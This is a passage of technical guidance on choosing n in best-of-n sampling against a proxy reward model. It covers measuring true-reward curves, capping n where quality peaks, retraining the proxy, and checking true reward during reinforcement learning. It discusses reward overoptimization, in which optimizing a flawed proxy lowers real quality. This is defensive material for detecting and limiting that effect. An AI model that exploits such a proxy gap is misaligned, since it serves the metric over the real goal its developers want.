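If the curve is still rising at n = K, the developer can use any n up to K and choose it based on how much compute sampling takes. A curve measured only up to K can't rule out a decline beyond it. A developer who wants to use n = 1,000 should therefore draw pools of at least 1,000 outputs and label the top ones.

If the curve peaks, the developer should cap n at the peak and confirm the choice on prompts that weren't used to make it. In Gui and colleagues' tests, caps chosen this way raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points for the six harmful pairings, compared with always using n = 32. Over all 65 pairings, the average gain was under one point because most needed no cap. If best-of-2 is already worse than a single draw, the developer should stop selecting on that proxy for that task.

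A plateau is also a reason to cap n, but only to save compute. On grade-school mathematics, one reward model's curve peaked at n = 12. Correctness was 0.7 points lower at n = 256, a difference that could be noise, so using n = 12 gives about the same quality with a twentieth of the sampling. Exactly where a plateau peaks means little, so the sensible choice is the smallest n whose score is within the margin of error of the peak.

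More true-reward labels are worth collecting when the margin of error at the intended n includes both a useful gain and a harmful loss. Larger pools extend the curve to higher n, but making it more precise takes more prompts, about four times as many to halve the margin of error. Labels can also be used to retrain the proxy. If the top-ranked outputs are bad in a recognizable way, comparisons between them and good outputs address the problem more directly than another large batch of ordinary comparisons.

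Reinforcement learning can produce outputs that a pool from the original model would never contain. The developer should therefore also draw and label a new pool from the partly trained model at regular intervals, and stop training when the average true reward stops rising.
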